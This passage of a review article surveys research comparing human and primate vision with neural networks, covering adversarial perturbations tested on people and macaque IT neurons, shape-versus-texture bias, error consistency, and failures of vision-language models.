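Flipping the perturbation left to right is a stricter control than flipping it upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. The unflipped versions looked more distorted, but a further experiment showed that people weren't choosing on that basis. The pairs with two different targets are the most convincing evidence, since people looked at the same two pictures and chose differently depending on the question.

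In all three tasks, people's choices were biased in the same direction as the networks', and the bias grew with the size of the perturbation. Averaged over all sizes, the bias was 3 to 5 percentage points above chance for the cat pictures and 5 to 7 points for the other two tasks. Even at 2 steps out of 255, the 52% agreement in the task with two different targets was about 3.5 standard errors above chance. People asked what a single altered picture showed made few mistakes, even at 16 steps.

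The researchers designed each perturbation to fool six networks at once and to keep working when they rotated, shrank or shifted the picture. Such perturbations sometimes contain shapes that people can make out, so the result is weak evidence about perturbations made against one network, like the panda's. Elsayed and colleagues had suspected that blurring the networks' input as the eye does was important for fooling people, but Veerabadran and colleagues found no reliable benefit from it.

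To find out what people were responding to, the researchers also made perturbations with convolutional networks and with transformers, and asked people which result looked more like the target. People reliably chose the transformers' versions. Those perturbations tended to follow edges already in the picture, and people's preference for an image rose slightly with the amount of edge in its perturbation (a correlation of 0.16). So part of the effect may come from perturbations faintly redrawing outlines. The researchers favour a more general explanation, that people and networks have both picked up subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

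People seem to use some of the evidence in perturbations, though very little. Ilyas and colleagues had assumed that people don't use any of it.

### Perturbations made with robust networks

The effects described so far are small. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got large effects by changing the network they attacked. They used several copies of ResNet50, a standard convolutional network. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with L2 limits of 1, 3 or 10. They perturbed photographs against each copy and showed the resulting images to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each, with no noise afterwards. People then chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

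They measured perturbations by their L2 norm and focused on sizes up to 30. Random noise of that size doesn't stop people from recognising the object. Two photographs picked at random are typically about 130 apart, and the largest possible distance is 388.

Perturbations made with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Perturbations of size 30 made with the network trained at a limit of 3 led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbation was designed to produce a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target category, within the same limit, had almost no effect. The results changed little between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so unlike the misreading of the spider, these effects don't depend on a brief glance.

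Adversarial training may make such a difference because it changes which features an attack has to alter. An attack changes whatever the network is most sensitive to, which in an ordinary network includes the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. An adversarially trained network relies on those less, so an attack mostly has to alter larger structures that people also use, such as outlines, eyes and fur. If this explanation is right, the effect on people should depend on how the network was trained, and it did. Training at a limit of 1 gave much weaker effects on people than training at 3, and training at 10 did not strengthen them further.

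The size of the perturbation alone can't explain the result. An L2 norm of 30, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. Elsayed and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32 and found a much weaker effect.

#### Fooling people or redrawing the picture

Gaziv and colleagues describe their perturbations as "wormholes", short routes from one human category to another. Whether the routes are short depends on the comparison. A perturbation of size 30 is less than a quarter of the distance between typical photographs, but 15 times the L2 limit of 2 that researchers commonly use to test networks on pictures of this size. An attacker could use a change of that size to turn 300 black pixels white, enough to draw a small outline.

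If most people look at an altered photograph of a dog and say "bird", they aren't necessarily wrong. The attack may have added bird-like features, which would make "bird" a fair description of the new picture. Assuming that the original label stays correct is fairly safe for changes of 2 steps out of 255, but much less safe here, because the only evidence about what the new picture shows is what people say about it. The experiment shows that small, well-chosen changes can alter which category people choose, and that a robust network can be used to find those changes. Because the ordinary network's perturbations didn't change people's answers, the experiment doesn't show that people make the mistakes ordinary networks make.

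### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tried to produce images that people would disagree about. They used an image generator to make handwritten digits, steering it so that two networks would give different answers, such as "3" and "7", or so that a single network would be undecided between the two. After removing careless participants, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people. For most images, most answers were one of the two intended digits, and people disagreed at least somewhat on more than half of the images.

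The networks were poor at predicting which images people would disagree about. One network's uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.08 with people's disagreement, though this rose to 0.74 after further training on people's answers. The researchers then tuned networks to 18 individuals and generated digits meant to make particular pairs of them disagree. The share of images on which the two people chose different digits from the intended pair rose by about 3 percentage points. Among those images, the share on which each person chose the digit intended for them rose by about 12 points. People evidently differ in stable ways that a network can learn. But nobody was fooled the way a network is fooled by the panda, because an ambiguous digit has no right answer and these were new images rather than small changes to existing ones.

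Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks put the boundaries between categories where people do, as the results of Gaziv and colleagues might suggest. They generated 1,008 images that two robust networks confidently labeled differently, one as a lion, for example, and the other as a race car. They used a generator trained on photographs, so the images contained object-like forms instead of static. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

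The two networks always give opposite answers to such an image, so on average they match people half the time. A network that saw the images as people do would match them on nearly all of these images. In simulations where one network's predictions did determine people's answers, that network matched them 86% to 88% of the time. The four real networks agreed with people on only 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to target each one. Other people's majority answer predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The networks did no better on images where all ten viewers agreed, or on answers that people said they were certain of.

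Part of this comes from designing the images to exploit a particular network's weaknesses. Seventeen other robust networks, which the researchers had not used to make the images, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more than the rest did. Nobody can design an image to exploit one person's weaknesses in the same way, so individual people may have blind spots that no experiment has found.

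These results limit what we can conclude from Gaziv and colleagues' success. Adversarial training only requires a network to keep the same answer for images close to the training photographs. A robust network can therefore predict well which changes to a picture will affect people, yet still disagree with them about many pictures further from those photographs.

### Bias and control

A faint pattern can bias people's decisions without determining them. With perturbations of 2 steps out of 255, people choosing between paired pictures went the expected way 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3% of trials. If each choice depends on evidence plus noise that follows a bell curve, 52% corresponds to a push of about 0.05 standard deviations and 85.3% to about 1.05, roughly 20 times as large. The comparison is rough because people's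 choices also vary when their attention wanders, but inattention could hardly explain such a large gap.

People and networks differ more clearly when asked what a picture shows. The visible object affects people's answers more than the faint pattern does, while the reverse is true of an ordinary network. In *Adversarial examples for humans*, a talk about both Google studies, Elsayed (2021) argued that people's category boundaries are surprisingly similar to those of a group of convolutional networks. Elsayed added that the perturbations have very small effects on people but completely confuse the models, which limits the similarity considerably. People and networks respond to some of the same faint evidence, but a network that misclassifies a clearly visible vase because of that evidence gives it much more weight than a person does.

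## Whether the brain can be attacked in the same way

People may look more robust than networks partly because attackers can get much less information about a brain. An attacker who has a network's parameters can follow its gradient for thousands of steps on one picture, but someone attacking a brain has no gradient and far fewer trials. In the monkey experiment described below, a day of recording produced about 20,000 responses, while the same researchers used at least 25,000 gradient steps to attack a single network unit with a single picture.

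Random changes are a poor substitute for a direct attack, so researchers attack a network that stands in for the brain and hope the result also fools people. Networks also hold up fairly well against attacks designed on a different network, as Szegedy and colleagues found with digit classifiers. So experiments have tested people only against a weaker attack than the one that reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to zero.

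In 2015 the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested that each person's brain may have its own vulnerabilities. If so, a picture that misleads one person might not mislead anyone else, and finding it would require a detailed model of that person's brain. Experiments in which everyone sees the same pictures can't rule this out.

### A six-day attack on one monkey

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) built such a model for a small part of one macaque's brain. They recorded from 21 sites in IT cortex, each covering several neighbouring neurons. Their model was an adversarially trained ResNet50 with an added layer that had one output per site.

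Each day the researchers used the model to calculate perturbations that should change one site's response as much as possible. They showed the monkey the original and perturbed photographs for 100 milliseconds each, then retrained the model on the responses and used it to make the next day's perturbations. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest perturbations, with an L2 norm of 1, grew by a factor of 2.7.

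To compare sites with network units, they divided the change in response by its normal spread:

$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \leq \varepsilon} |\,r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\,|\Big]$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the response of site or unit $i$ to picture $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its responses to many unaltered pictures. In an ordinary ResNet50, attacks changed the units' responses by more than ten standard deviations on average. The monkey's sites were about a tenth as sensitive as those units, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites.

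The figure for the monkey is a lower bound, because the model may have missed perturbations that would have had a larger effect. To avoid mistaking noise for an effect, Guo and colleagues also counted a change as positive only if it went in the direction the model had predicted. The comparison with robust networks is therefore conservative, but it rests on one animal and compares sites that each pool several neurons with single units in the network.

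The perturbations could also override a site's preference for one category of image. One site normally responded weakly to dogs, but a small change to a photograph of a dog made it respond as strongly as it did to its preferred category. Guo and colleagues give the average L2 norm of the change needed as slightly over 2.5 in their text and 4.0 in a figure. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1.73, so the average change was equivalent to turning two to five black pixels white. Spread evenly over the picture, it would shift each colour value by 1.6 to 2.6 steps out of 255. At an L2 norm of 10, sites fired an average of 310 spikes per second in response to the perturbed pictures, compared with 216 for their preferred categories, and the pictures usually didn't look like those categories.

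People can barely see the smallest of these perturbations, if at all. In a separate test, 50 people saw two pictures in quick succession and said whether they were identical. With perturbations of size 1, they were right 51% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Fragile neurons and fragile observers

Guo and colleagues offered two explanations for the apparent paradox that primate vision seems robust although its neurons are so sensitive. Recognition might be less robust than people assume, or the brain might correct the neurons' errors by combining signals from many of them, in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) or in a later area.

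Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is a paradox only if inferior temporal cortex (IT) represents categories sparsely, with a few neurons for each. If the monkey still saw a dog while its "dog-averse" site fired strongly, that site can't have determined what the monkey saw. They add that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

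Attacks on single sites can't reveal whether a small change to a picture could shift many sites slightly at once, which could have a larger effect on recognition. Suppose a later brain area recognises dogs from the average of 1,000 sites. A perturbation that raises one site by three standard deviations and leaves the others alone moves that average by only 0.003 standard deviations. Another perturbation might raise all 1,000 sites by a tenth of a standard deviation. That would move the average by 0.1, about 33 times as much, though no single site would look fragile.

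The reply is right about what follows from the data, but it assumes the monkey was not fooled. The monkey only had to keep its eyes on the screen and did not have to report what it saw.

### Changing faces

An earlier experiment did measure both neural activity and people's judgments, using much larger changes to the pictures. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) altered human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look like human ones, and patterns of noise to look like human faces. They recorded from face-selective neurons in the IT cortex of two macaques and trained a simple classifier to tell from the neurons' activity which kind of picture the animal was viewing. They counted an altered picture as a success if the classifier assigned it to the target category. They also asked people to categorise the pictures,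 giving them at least a second to look at each.

They altered the pictures in several ways, including blending in the most similar face from the target category, attacking 14 networks at once, and attacking a network fitted to the responses of 22 neurons in one of the monkeys. They measured the changes by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value, and went up to 800, which corresponds to a typical change of 28 steps out of 255.

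| Change | Best success on neurons, at MSE 800 | Best success on people, at MSE 800 | MSE that fools people half the time | MSE that fools networks half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% | 64% | 750 | 2.1 |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% | 77% | 550 | 4.3 |
| Noise to human face | 91% | 94% | 70 | 5,310 |

The 69% is hard to interpret because blurring and other untargeted damage to the images also made the neurons' response to monkey faces resemble their response to human faces. In the first row, the best method for neurons worked almost as well with its perturbation turned upside down (16%). The human judgments are easier to interpret because the best targeted changes always worked better than the controls.

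For the two changes between kinds of face, Yuan and colleagues calculated that networks needed over 100 times less change than people, measured by MSE. Because MSE is a squared measure, the same thresholds differ by factors of only about 11 and 19 in L2 distance. Yuan and colleagues warn that the ratio is probably too high, because they could optimise an attack on the networks directly but had to attack people through a stand-in. In the last row, people needed less change than the networks, partly because people readily see faces in noise and partly because the networks had to rank "human face" above 1,000 other labels.

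Pictures made by attacking the 14 networks had almost no effect on the monkeys' neurons and were generally ineffective on people. The model fitted to monkey neurons produced the human-to-monkey changes that worked best on people, although it had learned from only 22 neurons in another species. For the other two kinds of change, simple blending worked best on people. Whether a picture worked on the neurons also predicted whether it worked on people, about as well as differences between individuals allowed. At this perturbation size, changes in IT activity and changes in perception therefore tend to go together. But the perturbations are large enough to add visible monkey-like features, so the results don't show whether perception follows the neurons when the change is nearly invisible.

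### Steering several sites at once

If categories depend on the combined activity of many neurons, an attacker has to control a pattern of activity. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues tried to do this in three macaques, usually with about ten IT sites at a time. On the first day, they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet50 to the sites' responses to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they used the model to perturb new photographs so that activity would rise at chosen sites and stay the same at the rest. They showed the monkeys the perturbed photographs the next day.

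Activity moved in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations on average, which is a large shift because a site's responses to ordinary photographs span roughly four. The shift was 2.6 times as large as the unwanted side effects on individual pictures. The ratio rose to 4.9 when the researchers averaged the activity over many pictures, because the side effects pointed in different directions and partly cancelled. In one demonstration, they used a sequence of 11 target patterns to spell "MIT" in the activity of six sites.

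This weakens the idea that small perturbations can only disturb one site at a time. Still, ten sites are a tiny sample of IT, which has about 10 million neurons in the macaque. Gaziv and colleagues judged by eye that the perturbations were nearly imperceptible, and did not test what the monkeys perceived. They suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept. If that's right, an attacker could change IT activity a lot without changing what the animal sees.

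*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports that electrically stimulating high-level visual cortex, at sites chosen with a model, significantly altered two macaques' choices in a recognition task. Applying current directly to the cortex is a much cruder intervention than adding a faint pattern to a photograph, so the result shows only that activity in this region can influence choices.

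The work on populations also gives a rough idea of how much an attacker loses by designing the attack on a model of the brain. Gaziv and colleagues simulated their experiment on an artificial "monkey" built from units of the same network their model was based on, so the attacker only had to learn how the network's features mapped onto the recorded sites. Even with as much data as ImageNet provides, the ratio of intended effect to side effects was one fifth of what the model predicted. With a real monkey, the network also differs from the brain to some unknown degree.

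### Good predictors can be poor attackers

A network that stands in for the brain can predict its responses to photographs well and still be useless for attacking it. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, fitted a standard ResNet50 and an adversarially trained one to neurons in macaque face areas. The two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps that should have raised or lowered a recording site's activity by set amounts.

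With the robust network, actual activity followed the intended steps with an average correlation of 0.855 over five sites, compared with 0.470 for the standard network. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust network's changes emphasised the contours of faces, while the standard network's were mostly textures such as hair and fur. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes an extension to ten networks and five macaques, with recordings from earlier visual areas as well as IT. Most networks again predicted neural activity about equally well, and the adversarially trained ones gave consistent control over it.

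Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) explain the gap in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* through the regression behind brain scores, which predicts a neuron's response as $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}$ from the network's features $\mathbf{x}$ and the fitted weights $\mathbf{w}$. An attack changes the image to move the features along $\mathbf{w}$. If a feature hardly varies among natural photographs, a badly wrong weight on it barely affects predictions for those photographs, but the attack still changes the feature in proportion to that weight.

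Suppose a neuron responds only to feature A, with a weight of 1. Feature A has a variance of 1 among photographs and feature B a variance of 0.0001. A regression that wrongly gives B a weight of 3 still accounts for over 99.9% of the neuron's variation. If the features are moved one unit along the fitted weights (1, 3), the regression predicts a change of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, but the neuron's response changes by only $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, because most of the movement is in feature B, which doesn't affect the neuron. According to Wang and colleagues, networks that fail at control tend to produce fine-grained patterns of this kind.

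Models that predict human brain activity are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, fitted networks to fMRI recordings from areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Perturbations too small to notice, with an L2 norm of 5, drastically changed the predictions of models based on standard networks, though a perturbation made for one model often did not work on another. The predictions of models based on robust networks changed much less. The fMRI recordings covered only unaltered pictures, so the study could not test whether the perturbations would change the brain's own responses. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, found that robust networks also predicted brain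 responses to sound more accurately when the sounds were designed to make two models disagree, but the difference disappeared with natural sounds.

So when an attack made with ordinary networks fails on people, one likely reason is that it changed the image in ways the brain ignores. That is a real difference between brains and ordinary networks, but it doesn't show how people would respond to an attack built with a better model. The success of robust networks is also limited evidence. Reznik and colleagues point out that a perturbation can transfer between systems that are only partly similar, so using a network to control an animal's neurons doesn't show that the two divide pictures into categories in the same way.

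### An experiment that would decide

Guo and colleagues proposed repeating their procedure with behaviour instead of neurons. A monkey or a person would identify what each picture shows, and researchers would fit a model to that individual's answers, design perturbations with an L2 norm of perhaps 5 or less, test them the next day and refit the model. Flipped versions of the perturbations would serve as controls. Showing the perturbed pictures to other people would test Kriegeskorte's suggestion, since a private vulnerability should affect only the person the attack was built for. Recording from a monkey's IT at the same time would show whether its choices stay the same while responses at individual sites change, as Lonnqvist and colleagues assume.

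Attacking a person through their answers alone would be slow, because a choice between two labels carries at most one bit of information, far less than the spike counts from 21 sites. If the person began to misname clearly visible objects, that would mean recognition itself is fragile. A failed attack would be harder to interpret, because the model might have missed the weakness. Researchers could check this by attacking ordinary and robust networks under the same restrictions, with no gradients and the same number of answers to learn from. If the procedure could not fool even an ordinary network, its failure on a person would be little evidence that human recognition is robust.

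## How networks and people differ on ordinary and degraded images

An attack searches for a network's weakest points, so it reveals little about how the network behaves on other images. Researchers have therefore also compared networks with people on images not optimised to fool either, such as silhouettes, photographs with misleading textures, and photographs with added noise or blur.

### Shape and texture

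If a picture combines the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people almost always call it a cat. ResNet-50 classified one such picture as an Indian elephant, with a probability of 63.9%. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories. The researchers told people there was no right answer, to avoid steering them.

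Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all the answers that match either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified images by texture more often than by shape, with a shape bias of 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

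The shape-bias formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks. A model that classified 12 of the 1,280 images by shape and matched neither cue on the rest would have a shape bias of 100%. A high shape bias therefore means little unless the model's accuracy is also reasonable.

Networks with a texture bias may still be able to use shape. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, searched for shapes without colour or texture that a network would assign to a chosen ImageNet label. They succeeded for about 90% or more of the 1,000 labels on each of seven networks. But they optimised the shapes to get those labels from the networks, so some may be closer to fooling images than to outlines a person would recognise.

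### Equal scores, different mistakes

Two systems can classify the same share of images correctly and still fail on different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this called error consistency. It uses only whether each system was right or wrong on each image. Write $c_{\text{obs}}$ for the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected share is

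$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond that, as a fraction of the most there could be. Statisticians know it as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the images by chance alone. Their accuracy is the same in every row of this table, but κ depends on how many mistakes they share.

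| Images both get wrong | Images both get right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 70 | 80% | 0.375 |
| 4 | 64 | 68% | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 60% | −0.25 |

On the cue-conflict images, the average κ between two people was 0.331, roughly what they would get by sharing half their mistakes in the example above. Between ResNet-50 and a person, it was 0.068. CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections, was then a leading model of the primate visual system because it predicted brain recordings so well, but its mistakes were no more like people's. Its κ with people was 0.066, slightly below the 0.080 of the much older AlexNet, while its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711.

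Small samples make κ unreliable. If two equally accurate observers make unrelated mistakes, chance typically moves κ away from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ images, or 0.08 for 160 images and 0.03 for 1,280. Some tests in this field use only 80 or 160 images. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) is about this problem.

Similar mistakes are weaker evidence about strategy than different mistakes, because two systems can reach the same answers by different steps. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann treat a κ near zero as a sign of different strategies, which is reasonable when people agree well with one another on the same images.

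### What larger training sets changed

People used to be far better than networks at recognising degraded pictures. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this was still true by showing 17 sets of altered images to 90 people and 52 networks. The images included sketches, silhouettes, rotated pictures, and pictures with noise, blur or low contrast. The people gave 85,120 answers in total.

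The best networks matched or beat people on most of the 17 sets. Training on more images helped most, with between 14 million and 940 million instead of about one million. The comparison somewhat favours the networks, because people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds before a burst of noise replaced it. The researchers chose this limit to reduce the influence of feedback in the brain, and acknowledge that people might do better with more time.

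The networks' mistakes changed less than their accuracy. On 12 of the 17 sets, more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were still more accurate, and the networks closest to them in accuracy also made the most human-like errors. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, did best on these five sets. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate than people overall, but its error consistency with them was poor.

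Some of these distortions may have been in the training data of networks trained on web images. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced a harder set of distortions for such models, and found error consistencies of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people.

Networks with stronger adversarial training had a higher shape bias but coped worse with ordinary degradation. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%. Training a network to resist tiny optimised changes evidently doesn't make it resist large random ones, even though perturbations made with adversarially trained networks affect people most.

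#### Image generators as classifiers

A classifier learns only to tell labels apart, while an image generator has to learn what whole objects look like. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested whether this makes generators more like people. They turned two generators, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, into classifiers. They added noise to a picture and had the generator restore it once for each label, using prompts such as "a bad photo of a dog" and "a bad photo of a clock". The classifier's answer was the label whose restored picture came closest to the original.

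Imagen had a shape bias of 99% and Stable Diffusion 93%, compared with 92% to 99% for individual people. Imagen's error consistency with people was 0.31, the highest of any model at the time. The generators could restore the duck-rabbit drawing as either a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right, which are the two ways people see it.

Most of this has a more mundane explanation. Imagen works on pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, so anyone using it first has to shrink the picture, which removes fine texture. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) shrank or blurred the test images before classifying them with an openly available version of CLIP, which they did not retrain.

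| | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| CLIP | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| CLIP, images blurred | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

Wolff and colleagues argue that blurring works because the eye's optics and the early stages of human vision also remove fine detail, especially at a brief glance. A filter built from measurements of human contrast sensitivity raised CLIP's error consistency to 0.365, about the same level as blurring did. So part of the difference between people's mistakes and a network's probably arises before recognition begins.

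Part of the gap also comes from how κ is calculated. A model that never makes a mistake agrees with a person as often as the person is right, which is also what chance predicts, so its κ is zero. Models that are much more accurate than people therefore can't score highly. According to Wolff and colleagues, the best possible error consistency on this benchmark is 0.674, for a model that is 67% accurate. Blurring lowered CLIP's accuracy from 78% to the human level of 72%, which made a higher κ easier to reach. But its κ of 0.37 is still well below the best possible score, so accuracy doesn't explain the whole difference between the model and people.

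A network's training goal also seems to affect how closely it matches people. Imagen and CLIP differ in design and training data as well as in their goals, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of learning to generate images. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept the design and data fixed and trained 11 versions of one network with different weightings of two goals, predicting an image's label and modelling which images are likely to occur. They compared the versions with people on six tests, including shape bias, error consistency and judgments of how glossy a surface looks. On every test, the most human-like version had been trained on a mixture of the two goals.

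### Mistakes along a scale of difficulty

Averages over many distortions can hide where networks and people part ways. A blur setting of 5 and a noise setting of 5 have nothing in common, and at extreme settings nobody can recognise anything. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore reanalysed the 2021 data by placing every distortion on one scale, according to how much it hurt people's performance:

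$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

Here $\bar{l}_d$ is people's average accuracy on distorted images, $\bar{l}_{ud}$ is their average accuracy on undistorted images, and $s_{ud}$ is how much people vary on the undistorted images. All three use the log-odds of a correct answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of the accuracy $p$. Suppose people get 95% of undistorted images right (log-odds of 2.94), with $s_{ud}$ = 0.5, and 80% of images with a certain blur (log-odds of 1.39). The blur's score is then (1.39 − 2.94) / 0.5 = −3.1.

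The 65 distortion settings fell into four groups, ranging from those with almost no effect to those that left people guessing. Xu and colleagues excluded the last group, because it has no human pattern to match, and compared the mild distortions with the remaining severe ones.

- **Mild distortions:** convolutional networks made more human-like errors than transformers that had learned from labelled images alone, although the transformers were typically more accurate on clean pictures.
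- **Severe distortions:** the order reversed. With heavy blur or noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero.

Models trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, were the most consistently human-like across both groups, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

The reversal may occur because shape and texture usually indicate the same label. When both are visible, a network that relies on texture can succeed and fail on the same pictures as a person who relies on shape. Severe blur removes the texture, so the network and the person then succeed and fail on different pictures. If this is right, a network can look human-like on easy images even though it relies on a different feature than people do.

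Xu and colleagues also checked whether two observers who both got an image wrong chose the same wrong label. On low-contrast pictures, people agreed strongly about which images were hard but much less about which wrong label to choose. κ does not measure this difference because it counts all mistakes as the same. The finer comparisons are limited because only four people saw each distortion setting, and the families of models differ in their training data as well as their design.

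### Models that answer questions about pictures

In 2024, *Vision language models are blind* reported that leading chat models that accept images often failed at tasks simpler than identifying an object, such as counting how many times two lines cross or telling whether two circles overlap. *The illusion-illusion*, also from 2024, tested models on pictures that resemble famous visual illusions but contain no illusion. The models often described the illusion anyway.

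*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found a similar problem with altered versions of familiar things. For example, when a logo that normally has three stripes is given a fourth, models tend to answer that it has three. In both cases the answer matches what such pictures usually show rather than what is in this one. People's expectations also influence what they see, and someone glancing at the logo might well miss the extra stripe, but they would have no trouble counting the stripes if asked. A later test, *CounterCount* (2026), is designed to diagnose this kind of bias in counting.

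*A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties* (2025) compared the mistakes people and a model made when answering questions about objects in pictures. Both sometimes overlooked something or read an ambiguous question differently. But 9 of the 25 model errors examined were ones a person would be very unlikely to make, such as counting a glass as a metal object or counting something that wasn't there. None of the 25 human errors was like that. The sample is small, but a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

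The most recent broad comparison, Athreya and Malladi's *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), is more favourable to the models. It tested 45 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. One task used 80 of the silhouettes from the 2018 texture study and compared the models' answers with those ten people gave in the original study. The people were right 72% of the time on average, and 34 of the models did better.

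Four of the 34 models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, also made mistakes that matched people's at least as closely as two people's mistakes match each other. Their κ was 0.54 to 0.59, compared with an average of 0.489 between two people. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of the human level. These figures are imprecise because there were so few images, and people saw each silhouette only briefly, while the models had no such limit. Even so, the earlier finding that networks and people fail on different silhouettes no longer holds for every model.

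Models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on others. In one test, people and models saw three objects and picked the odd one out. None of the seven smaller, openly available chat models did better than always picking the same position, which would match people's usual choice 39% of the time. Ten of the 23 proprietary models beat CLIP, which scored 49.8%, the best of any encoder trained on images alone or on images with captions.

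In another test, models counted the differently coloured groups of points in a chart. Earlier research suggests that people can keep track of between 6 and 12 colours at once. The models' accuracy did not follow that limit in any model family. This difference from people is not a failure, because there is no obvious reason to expect a system that can examine every pixel to share a limit on what people take in at a glance.

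Athreya and Malladi did not test models on line crossings, altered logos or false illusions, and newer flagship models have since replaced the ones they tested, so we don't know which of the failures from 2024 and 2025 remain in the strongest models of late 2026. Developers can easily generate simple diagrams in bulk for training, so an older model's failure is poor evidence that a new model will fail in the same way.

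### Shortcuts, and the role of training data

The usual explanation for these differences is shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training images and similar test images but fails when conditions change. Jaini and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a cow on grass but not on a beach. Most photographs of cows include grass, so a network can score well on them by relying partly on the grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) made the idea a general account of how networks fail. The fragile features that adversarial attacks exploit fit the same pattern, except that people can barely see them.

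Texture is often enough to classify an ImageNet photograph. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that uses only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, with no information about how they fit together. The right label was among its five best guesses for 70.0% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore reach most of ResNet-50's accuracy without learning the outline of any object, and training rewards the correct labels it produces this way.

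Shortcuts could also explain why networks agree so well. Networks with different designs can find the same shortcuts if they learn from the same photographs. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues predicted from this that two copies of one network trained on very different images should share fewer mistakes than two different networks trained on the same images. They found evidence for this prediction.

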